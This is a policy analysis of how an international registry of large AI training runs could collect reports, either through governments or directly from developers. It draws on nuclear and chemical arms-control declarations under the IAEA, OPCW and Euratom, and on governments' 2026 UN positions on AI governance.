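Any reporting threshold in FLOP will need revision as training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues would allow changes after their proposed treaty takes effect. Whether a new threshold would bind American companies depends on how Congress wrote the statute implementing the treaty.

In the methyl bromide case, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA, by not counting existing stocks first, had authorised more new production than the treaty's members had agreed to. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim without deciding whether the EPA had followed the agreement. It held that decisions the members made after the United States ratified the treaty were political commitments that federal courts could not enforce. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have given law-making power to an international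 body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges gave the example that if diplomats agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit under an existing treaty on saving fuel, American drivers would not have to obey it.

This reasoning stems from a worry about democracy. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the debate. Critics object that Americans have little control over international bodies that could restrict their freedom, while defenders reply that countries sometimes cannot solve shared problems or enforce an agreement without such bodies.

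Congress had treated "adjustments" to the treaty differently. The Montreal Protocol lets its members adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new ratification, and Congress defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include such adjustments, so that definition changes with the treaty. But for methyl bromide, Congress also told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, regardless of later changes. Both sides in the case agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, so the court never ruled on whether a provision that changes with the treaty is constitutional.

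Suppose an AI treaty and the US statute both set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the agency later lowers its figure to 10^25. A developer in Texas plans a run of 4 × 10^25. If the statute contains a fixed number, American law doesn't require the developer to report, although other countries may expect the US government to declare the run. Congress could amend the statute each time the agency changes its figure, but that might take years. It could instead define the threshold as whatever figure the agency currently uses, which would be fast but open to a constitutional challenge. The safest choice seems to be to let the Commerce Department set the threshold by regulation and require it to consider the agency's figure. That would take months, and an administration might refuse to follow the agency, but a US official would make the rule and US courts could review it.

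A court could give the agency's guidance more weight when it explains a term already in the treaty. In the methyl bromide case, a concurring judge distinguished a 1975 case in which another appeals court had used a later agreement among airlines to interpret an unclear phrase in the Warsaw Convention. By the same logic, a court might consult the agency on whether "training" includes generating synthetic data. It would be much less likely to enforce a number that the treaty left the agency to choose.

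The ruling came from one appeals court, and the Supreme Court has not decided the status of a treaty body's later decisions. But *Medellín* supports the same conclusion, so it would be risky to design a registry on the assumption that the Court will give those decisions more weight.

### The position in China

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties, but has no general rule on whether a ratified treaty binds companies directly. Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take "appropriate measures" to carry out treaties, and forbids carrying them out in ways that harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Under some Chinese statutes, courts must apply treaty rules in commercial matters such as shipping, but a duty to report to a regulator would more likely come from Chinese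 legislation than directly from a treaty.

Seabed mining again offers a model. A 2016 Chinese law requires a company to get a permit from the national ocean authority before it applies to the International Seabed Authority for a contract. Once it has the contract, the company must report regularly to both the Chinese government and the International Seabed Authority. China has therefore already accepted that its companies can report directly to an international body, provided the government controls who may apply and also receives reports.

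China has no well-known court ruling like the one in the methyl bromide case. A new FLOP threshold would probably need a Chinese regulation too, but a ministry could issue one quickly if an existing law gave it the authority. The greater uncertainty is political, because Article 31 gives the government grounds to refuse a change it considers a threat to security.

### Does direct filing need a new kind of law?

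Direct filing does not need a new kind of international law. The simplest and oldest way to require it is for states to agree in a treaty to pass laws that make developers file with the international agency. Each national regulator then punishes developers that don't. A national law can name a foreign recipient for the reports even though a national regulator enforces it.

A global agency that could fine a developer on its own authority would be new. The Seabed Authority can penalise only companies that have signed its contracts, and the European Commission relies on powers that its member states gave it. But companies can file directly with an international body that lacks this power, provided that the treaty makes each state responsible for enforcing its own law.

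The United States would almost certainly need a new statute for either state declarations or direct filing. Congress could require companies to report to the US government or to the international body, so the need for legislation is a weak argument for state declarations over direct filing.

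## How do declarations by states work in nuclear and chemical arms control?

Most experience with state declarations comes from two treaties, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. In most member countries, companies report to their government, which then reports nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

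### A nuclear filing, from plant to agency

States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms, which require each state to set up a national system to account for and control all its nuclear material.

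Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel receives a batch of enriched uranium on 1 March. The operator measures the batch and enters it in the plant's accounts, which it must keep for at least five years. The national authority compares the operator's figure with the sender's and records the delivery in an inventory change report, which is due on 30 April, 30 days after the end of the month.

From time to time the operator also measures everything in the plant, and the state has 30 days to send the results. They show how much material is missing from the accounts:

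MUF = B + X − Y − E

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock at the start of a period plus what came in, minus what went out and the stock measured at the end. If a plant starts with 5,000 kg, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and then measures 5,092 kg, its MUF is 8 kg. Measurements are never exact, so some MUF is normal. The IAEA has to judge whether 8 kg is within the plant's margin of error.

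The IAEA compares the state's reports with the plant's records and takes its own measurements. Its standard terms require it to make full use of the state's accounting and avoid duplicating it, so a competent national authority saves the inspectors work. At a state's request, the IAEA exempts from safeguards up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium (counted by enrichment) and up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. States do not have to account for ore in a mine, and full reporting starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

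A delivery of nuclear material on 1 March can take 60 days to appear in a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. But the agency aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025). Written reports are too slow for that, so inspectors have to visit plants that hold this material between reports.

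A faster procedure applies in emergencies. A state must send the IAEA a special report without delay if unusual circumstances lead it to believe that material may be missing. This wording leaves the decision to the state. An operator who suspects a theft tells the government, which informs the IAEA if it agrees.

The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024.

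### What Iraq left out, and the reforms that followed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear fuel that Iraq declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council demanded full access, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors had not entered.

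The standard terms already gave the IAEA the right and duty to safeguard all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice its inspectors had compared accounts with stocks at declared sites, which tests whether a declaration is correct but does little to test whether it is complete. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared places. The Board also moved up the deadline for describing a new plant, which had usually been 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly finished. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, the state must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build.

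The larger reform was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that a state may sign with the IAEA. It extends the declaration well beyond nuclear material. A state has to describe:

- every building on a nuclear site;
- its uranium mines;
- factories that make centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material;
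- its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

The first declaration is due within 180 days, and most updates are due by 15 May each year. The duty is weaker for private research. If a company studies enrichment without government money or approval, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out and report it, since a government may not know what every private laboratory is doing.

These broader declarations have helped, but slowly. A table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) summarises the IAEA's findings for 2024. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared, and was still assessing whether they had left any out. It reached no conclusion on 15 states, one with a protocol and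 14 without, because they still used an outdated agreement that exempts countries with little nuclear material from most reporting.

A determined government can still refuse to report. In a summary of the IAEA's 2025 report on Iran, Nonproarchive (2025) describes several sites as part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and notes that Iran would not apply modified Code 3.1. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites later that month. By September, Iran had also stopped sending required reports on its declared facilities, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board.

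### A chemical filing, from company to agency

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far more companies, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but also a direct ingredient of mustard gas. A state must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year.

Suppose a British company made three tonnes in 2025. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, it reports this to the UK National Authority, an office in the energy ministry (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). The authority combines the company's report with submissions from other companies, universities and government bodies (UK government, *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, 2025). The UK's declaration for 2025 was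 due in The Hague by 31 March 2026.

The convention also requires advance notice. If the company expected to make more thiodiglycol in 2026, the UK had to declare this by 1 November 2025. If the company decided only later, the UK had to declare the extra production at least five days before it began.

Three tonnes would not normally bring an inspector, because routine inspections of thiodiglycol plants start above ten tonnes. The convention has similar pairs of thresholds for other chemicals. It sorts the most dangerous into three schedules, from nerve agents and other weapons in Schedule 1 to mass-produced industrial chemicals in Schedule 3, and adds a broad category for other organic chemicals. The OPCW (2025) gives these totals for the end of 2024:

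| Category | Main threshold for declaring, per year | Declarable facilities | Large enough to inspect | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |
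| Total | | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

At that rate, inspectors would visit a plant in the last category about once every 32 years. Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year, and Britain supported a return to that number in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. OPCW members were due to review the results for 2025 at their conference of 23 to 27 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

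Every declaration in this sample had already passed through a national authority, yet after 108 of the 200 visits inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three more visits were unnecessary because the declarations wrongly showed plants as large enough to inspect. Most of the faults seem to have been minor, since only 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and none left the inspectors uncertain about compliance.

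### Late and missing declarations

About a quarter of the states that have something to declare miss the annual deadline. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared relevant activities for 2024. Of these, 69 (77%) filed by the deadline of 31 March 2025 and 21 filed late. The on-time share for 2023 declarations was also 77%, or 68 of 88 states (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's June 2025 timeliness report (OPCW, 2025) gave a higher share for 2024, 83%, because its total left out seven late states that had not yet filed.

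The delays ranged from one day to a year. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late. Ten of the 21 filed within a month of the deadline, and the other 11 were at least five weeks late. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, one day before the next one was due. At the end of 2024, one member had still not filed its initial declaration under the convention.

States are late less often with advance declarations. Three of the 24 states that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 were late, as were two of the 37 that declared plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. Countries in these groups tend to have large chemical industries and experienced offices. China and the United States, which matter most for AI, met the March deadline in both 2025 and 2026.

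The United States submitted its first industry declaration almost three years late. It was due in May 1997, a month after the convention took effect. The government declared its chemical weapons on time, because the army held the stockpile and its records, but no law required private companies to report. Congress passed one in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued the detailed rules in December 1999, and the industry declaration reached The Hague in the spring of 2000. In the meantime, other members complained that inspectors were visiting their plants but not American ones.

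The American government had promised declarations before it had a statute that let it collect them from companies. The companies had not hidden anything, and requiring them to file directly with the international body would also have taken a statute.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Over the next ten years, a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compared the declaration with other evidence and kept finding gaps in it.

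By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its first declaration 20 times. The additions included a production facility, four research facilities, activities involving six warfare agents, and a substantial number of munitions. The OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Its Director-General concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete".

After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, Syria's new government began to cooperate with the OPCW. It handed over 34 boxes of documents, and in 2026 a senior UN official told the Security Council that the OPCW team could report a "significant amount" of undeclared items, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. In August the authorities and the OPCW destroyed 42 munitions, and by October Syria had regained its full membership rights, according to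 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Even a willing state may find it hard to declare everything. The new Syrian government has told OPCW members that it lacks the resources and expertise to complete the work alone, and the OPCW Secretariat agrees (OPCW, 2026).

Iraq and Syria each concealed a programme that the state itself ran. Reports from the operators would not have exposed either programme, because the operators worked for the government. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence about military AI projects than about private developers. A government might still cover for a private company whose models it considers vital to national security, but neither case shows how often that would happen.

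### What governments add and what they take away

A government can force companies to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires operators under IAEA safeguards to report changes in their inventories and possible losses of material, and violations can carry criminal penalties.

A national authority can also correct errors before the international agency sees them. It knows the local companies and speaks their language, and it may hold tax, customs or licensing records to compare with their figures. How much this helps depends on the authority. The IAEA warns governments in its reporting guide that the quality and timeliness of their declarations significantly affect how efficiently it can work. The OPCW's 108 recommendations for more information suggest that many national authorities forward declarations without examining them very closely.

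The third benefit is that one party answers for the whole country. If the IAEA cannot confirm that a state's nuclear material is being used peacefully, its Board can call on the government to act at once and can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency doesn't have to work out which company or ministry was at fault. But the government can also retaliate on behalf of the whole country, as Iran did when it stopped reports on facilities that were not in dispute.

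Governments slow reports down, partly because their offices need time and partly because the treaties allow the delay. They also make reports less detailed, because they negotiate what they will have to disclose. Under its standard terms, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and the Additional Protocol often requires only a "general description" of research. Confidentiality is one reason for these limits, and an agreement for companies to file directly might contain similar ones, since states would write that too.

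Reporting through a government reduces candour most when a company's report would embarrass that government. If companies filed directly, an engineer who found an error could correct it with the international agency the same day. With a state declaration, officials first have to decide whether to admit the error, and they may also worry about non-technical matters, such as a trade negotiation with a country on the agency's board.

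### Which features would suit training runs

National authorities help the OPCW partly by sorting reports from thousands of plants. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only a handful of companies, so it would need that help less.

The deadlines would need to change for AI training runs, because neither the OPCW's nor the IAEA's would give an international body time to ask questions before a run starts. A run that starts on 10 January 2027 and lasts 100 days ends on 20 April. On the OPCW's calendar, the report on past activities would be due at the end of March 2028, eleven months after the run ended. The IAEA's monthly rule would make the report due on 2 March, about halfway through the run.

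The convention's five-day rule for unplanned production is a better model. A developer usually has a firm FLOP estimate by then, and a national authority that handles only a few reports could forward one within a day or two. The treaty could also let the developer file directly if its government did not forward the report in time.

Data centres are easier to declare early because they take a year or more to build. A state could describe a large one as soon as it approved construction, as modified Code 3.1 requires for nuclear plants. The international body would then know the site, the planned power supply and the number of chips long before the first training run, so later notices could be short. States are well placed to make this declaration because they issue the building and grid permits.

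The chemical treaty's paired thresholds would also work well for AI training runs. A registry could require reports on runs above 10^25 FLOP and reserve routine inspections for those above 10^26. It could also borrow the treaty's three-year rule for Schedule 2, under which states must declare a plant that passed the threshold in any of the last three years or is expected to in the next year. A developer that had recently trained a very large model would then stay on the list even in a year when it trained none. States with nothing to declare could file a nil declaration, as six did at the OPCW by the March 2026 deadline. If a hidden run later came to light, the government would have signed a false statement and could not claim it had merely forgotten to report.

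Nuclear accounting is harder to copy. A registry could calculate the computing time missing from a data centre's records in the same way as MUF. In a 30-day month, 30,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 20 million, the other 1.6 million could have supplied about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and five such months would be enough for a run above the EU's threshold. But chips stand idle or break down, so an innocent gap of that size is quite likely. An inspector who doubts a uranium account can weigh the uranium again, but computing time can't be measured after it has passed, so the inspector would have to rely on the logs and on whoever kept them.

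A treaty could avoid a delay like the American one of 1997 by requiring each state to have its reporting law in force before it joins. The registry would start later in some countries, perhaps years later in the United States, but members would know from the first day that each government could compel its companies to report.

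## What happens when operators declare directly, as under Euratom?

Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which binds all EU member states, companies that hold nuclear material report to the European Commission instead of their own governments. The Commission then reports to the IAEA. This is the fullest example of direct filing, although the companies file with a regional body rather than a global one.

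### What the treaty lets the Commission do

Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes the Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". The users are mostly companies, so inspectors compare a plant with what its operator has declared. Articles 78 and 79 require operators to describe their plants and keep records.

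Under Article 81, the Commission's inspectors may enter plants, see data and question staff. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. Article 82 lets the Commission direct a government to end a company's violation by a set date. Under Article 83, the Commission can punish the company itself. Penalties range from a warning to up to four months under outside administrators or the removal of the company's nuclear material.

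### An operator's duties, in order

The European Commission's Regulation 2025/974 requires a company planning a plant to make reactor fuel to send a preliminary declaration to the Commission and the host country as soon as it has settled the main design options. By its first application for a construction licence, the company must also supply what it knows about the plant's owner, location, purpose and capacity. Inspectors can then plan their cameras, seals and measuring points while the design is still easy to change.

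The full technical declaration is due at least 200 days before the uranium arrives, here by 13 February 2027. It covers the plant's layout, the flow of material through it, the measuring methods and the accounting system. Inspectors have six months to comment or ask for more information, and the company normally has 30 days to reply. If both took all the time allowed, the inspectors would send their questions on 13 August and the company would answer on 12 September, after the first uranium had arrived.

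Once the company holds uranium, it must report any changes in its stock within 15 days of the end of each month, and it must file even if there were none. By 15 November each year, it also sends a programme of activities for the following year.

The company must measure all the material in the plant once every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. For a count on 1 June 2028, it would send the Commission a detailed plan by 22 April, 40 days ahead, and the results by 1 July.

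The regular reports contain what the company knows when it files, and it must correct them later if necessary. The Commission can ask for an explanation, normally due within three weeks. The company must also send a special report as soon as it becomes aware of a possible loss or unexplained gain of material, or of an unexpected failure of containment that would let somebody remove material. Because companies rather than governments decide when to send these reports, officials cannot hold back an embarrassing one.

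### What governments still do

National governments take part at several points. Under the treaty, companies must tell their national authorities what they have sent to the Commission. The Commission also adopts rules for each large plant, such as where to measure material and how often to count it. It must first consult both the operator and the government closely, and the government can ask for a revision.

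For the broader declarations under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the member state appoints a representative for each nuclear site. The representative collects the information and is responsible for sending the Commission a general description of the site on time. The operators are responsible for making sure the description is correct and complete, except for buildings without nuclear material, where the state is responsible.

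A government office can also file for many small holders, such as laboratories, under a single national scheme. Together they may hold no more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. For uranium enriched to 4%, the limit works out as:

1 ÷ 0.04² = 625 kg

The office supervises the holders, makes sure they count their material and sends the reports to the Commission. An AI registry with a low reporting threshold could divide the work the same way, with frontier developers filing directly and a national authority collecting reports from universities and small firms.

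### From the Commission to the IAEA

Article 32 of the regulation allows the Commission to pass operators' data to the IAEA, but the Commission's duty to report comes from separate agreements with the agency, the first of which took effect in 1977. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes the Commission's safeguards directorate as the "State System of Accountancy and Control" for Euratom's members, meaning that it does the job a national authority does elsewhere.

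For the IAEA, a report through Euratom works much like a state declaration and does not necessarily arrive any sooner. If a plant receives uranium on 1 March, its operator must tell the Commission by 15 April. The IAEA's deadline of 30 April would leave the Commission about two weeks to check the report and forward it.

During talks on the 1977 agreement, the Soviet Union and others objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. The agreement's preamble, reproduced by Law Insider, lists the design notifications, operating records, inspections and sanctions that Euratom already had. The negotiators agreed that the IAEA would use this system but verify its findings with independent measurements. In the early years, IAEA inspectors often attended Euratom's inspections as observers.

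In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to work more closely under the New Partnership Approach. They plan inspections together, share equipment and divide routine tasks, but each draws its own conclusions. This avoids duplicate measurements, but a faulty shared instrument could give both wrong results. An AI agency that relied on a regional body's tests would need to repeat some of them independently.

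### Results and sanctions

In 2022, the European Commission evaluated the previous regulation, which dated from 2005. It found that the system had largely met its aims at a reasonable cost, but that the rules had become less effective as technology changed and were too demanding for companies with small amounts of material. The Commission also heard from 85 operators and 23 national authorities, whose views mostly matched its own, according to its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023).

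The Commission was judging its own system and decided against a public consultation, partly because safeguards information is sensitive. The evaluation is evidence that companies can file directly for decades without the system breaking down, but it is weaker evidence that Euratom would catch a company determined to hide material.

The Commission has used its power to sanction companies. In 1990 it placed ANF, a German maker of reactor fuel, under outside administration for four months after the company shipped uranium to the United States by mistake. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. In 2006 the Commission formally warned the operator of Sellafield, a British nuclear site, about safeguards failures after a leak at a reprocessing plant had gone unnoticed for months.

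An earlier problem at Sellafield shows why Euratom also needs governments. Inspectors could not properly check the material in an old storage pond, and in 2004 the Commission directed the British government to produce a plan to fix this. A clean-up that large needed public money and national regulators' approval, so pressure on the operator alone would have achieved little.

Euratom's reporting rules are slow to change. The Commission finished its evaluation in 2022 and proposed a new regulation in December 2023. The Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, approved it in February 2025, and it took effect that July, according to the European Commission (2025). Companies won't switch to the new formats for their monthly reports until October 2028. An AI registry that took six years to revise its forms would probably be collecting information on obsolete training methods.

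Governments also retain some influence over what companies must report. The Commission's proposal included transfers of nuclear equipment and technology covered by agreements with other countries, but the final regulation applies only to nuclear material. The Commission has also promised to consult member states and companies before amending its guidelines on applying the rules, according to the Council of the European Union (2025).

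### Britain after Euratom

Britain left Euratom in January 2020 and stopped using its safeguards system at the end of that year. British operators used to file with the European Commission. They now file with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which reports to the IAEA. Operators did not report directly to the IAEA under either system, so comparing the two shows what happens when a national regulator replaces a supranational one.

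Britain had to build its own inspection service to do the work that the European Commission had done under Euratom. The *Safeguards annual report 2022* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes how inspectors compare companies' records with their reports, assess how the companies count their nuclear material, and check that plants match their declared designs. The companies pay the ONR fees for its safeguards work.

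The new British rules initially gave the ONR too little time to check reports. The government's response to a consultation, published as UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), sets out new deadlines:

| Report | Original deadline for operators | Britain's deadline to the IAEA | First proposal for operators | Final decision |
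|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | At least 7 days before packing | At least 10 days before the material leaves its last facility | 15 days | 13 days |
| Import | At least 4 days before unpacking | At least 2 days before unpacking | 9 days | 7 days |
| Design change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | 15 days | 23 days |

A company could report a design change on the last permitted day, leaving the ONR no time to check it before Britain's own report was due. The new deadline gives the ONR a week. Seven respondents opposed the proposed changes to notification times, and several operators did not see why the ONR needed longer. The government settled on a smaller change than it had first proposed.

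Like a national office, Euratom needs time to check reports before sending them on. It requires notice of exports at least eight working days before packing, and notice of imports at least five working days before unpacking.

Britain temporarily kept Euratom's questionnaires for describing plants and is now replacing them with the IAEA's. Operators said they would have to update management systems, retrain staff and collect different information. The government extended the planned transition from two years to three. It also decided to make companies keep their accounting and operating records for 30 years, up from five.

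But the government also dropped the requirement for companies to send a special report when they unexpectedly gain material, because the IAEA does not require one and companies already report such gains through another British procedure. It planned to bring the changes into force in July 2026, five and a half years after the ONR took over. If an AI registry used the international body's forms from the start, a country that later changed its filing route could at least keep the same questionnaires.

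### A timetable for training runs

To adapt the Euratom timetable to AI, the data centre could count as the plant and each training run as an event that the operator must report. Suppose a developer is building a data centre with 29,000 H100 chips and will start using it on 1 October 2027. The developer plans a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 February 2028.

| Euratom duty | Version for AI | Date in the example |
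|---|---|---|
| Preliminary declaration | Site, owner, power supply and approximate number of chips | No later than the first application for a building permit |
| Full declaration, 200 days ahead | Final number of chips, network and system for recording their use | 15 March 2027 |
| Yearly programme | Planned runs, with a range for the size of each | 15 November 2027 |
| Export notice, 8 working days ahead | Start date and FLOP estimate for the run | 20 January 2028 |
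| Monthly report, within 15 days | FLOP used so far and any change in the chips | 15 March 2028 for February |
| Special report, without delay | Theft of the model, or a run larger than declared | When the developer finds out |
| Yearly count, with 40 days' notice | Count of the chips in the building | Notice by 22 April for a count on 1 June 2028 |

The early declarations fit data centres well. The notice is due eight working days ahead, which is within the period when Erben and colleagues expect a developer to commit its computers to a run. A company that committed only three days ahead would have to delay its start or file a provisional estimate and correct it.

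Monthly reports are less suitable. The run uses about 10^24 FLOP a day, so the February report would show a cumulative total of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the March report 6 × 10^25. If the developer had declared a run of only 5 × 10^25, the March report would reveal the excess, but it could arrive as late as 15 April, when the run would have used about 7.4 × 10^25.

If a regional body collected the reports and forwarded them on the IAEA's 30-day schedule, the global agency might not know until 30 April. By then the run would have reached 8.9 × 10^25 and would have less than two weeks left. Weekly reports taken automatically from the computers' logs would be more useful, and a developer should have to report at once when it decides to exceed its declared figure.

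### What a global AI registry could not copy

The hardest part of Euratom to copy is its court. If a company keeps inspectors out, the court can order it to let them in. The company's own government already accepts the court's authority, and national officials must help enforce the order. The court can also protect companies from the Commission, and ANF sought that protection when it challenged its punishment. Without such a court, a global AI agency would have to ask a developer's government to get its inspectors in, even if the developer had reported its training run directly to the agency.

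The Commission's sanctions would also be hard to reproduce. Under the treaty, Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear programmes, though companies have the right to use them. This gives the Commission an unusually strong legal position when it removes material. No international body owns developers' chips, so states would have to give an agency the power to seize or disable them. Even then, seizing the chips after a run would not remove copies of the finished model stored elsewhere.

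A small group of neighbouring European countries granted the Commission these powers as they were joining their economies together, and the first detailed safeguards rules followed in 1959. Companies and officials have had more than six decades to get used to the system. The United States and China share no comparable institution, so an AI treaty could copy Euratom's forms and deadlines long before it could give an international body the Commission's powers.

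Inspectors cannot remeasure past computing time the way they can reweigh uranium. They could count the 29,000 chips in the example and check their serial numbers, so a yearly inventory would work for hardware. But the count would not show how many FLOP a particular run had used.

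## Why do governments object to companies reporting to an international agency?

Euratom's members could let companies report to the European Commission because they had already given it power over their nuclear industries. The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, have not offered an international body similar power over AI. The United States rejects international control of AI altogether, and China wants governments to agree on a system at the UN. Some objections apply only when companies file directly, while others would apply to any international registry, even if every report came from a government.

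### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, calling it a "globalist scheme". He said the United States would monitor the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's annual debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

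Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same position at the Security Council the next day. Talks there and elsewhere must not "drift towards global governance", he said, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He said American legislators would make rules for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. He had rejected "centralized control" at the Council a year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and he repeated the point in February 2026, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The policy therefore predates the AI incidents of the summer.

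Kratsios argued against regulation and control, and a registry that only received notices would involve neither. But he also ruled out "new global governance structures", which could include any kind of registry. The one exchange of AI information that the US government has accepted, the incident channel with China, runs between governments. It would probably accept declarations by states more readily than direct filing by companies, though nothing in either speech supports such declarations.

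China is more open to an international system. On 15 September its foreign ministry called the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The Russian technology site CNews reports that Ambassador Fu Cong called for a global system based on consensus at the Security Council. He also defended every state's right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

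RTTNews' *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026) quotes Fu telling technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". He did not say whether he meant national or international law. If the system worked by consensus, China could block any reporting duty it disliked.

A third group of countries wants to go further. On 21 September, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement, by the count in Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), though other outlets counted 21 or 22 countries. Finland and Norway organised it, and the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign. The signatories ask governments to explore an international institution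 that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

The signatories also want mandatory tests before release, enough access for independent evaluators and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account that draws on Politico, reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. The published accounts of the statement don't mention a registry of training runs or who would file with one.

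The heads of two companies that would have to report also spoke to the Security Council, in a session that ended without an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for "common global standards for testing AI models", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, and for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. He wanted accountable governments to shape those decisions and to cooperate internationally. Press accounts record no request from either man to report directly to an international agency, and Altman's argument supports reporting by governments at least as well as reporting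 by companies.

### Losing control of sensitive information

A notice of a training run discloses its size, site and dates. Satellite images already show large data centres, but they can't show when a training run will start or how many chips it will use. A hostile intelligence service could use that information to time a theft or sabotage. If companies report directly, the agency receives the notice before any official at home has decided whether it should leave the country.

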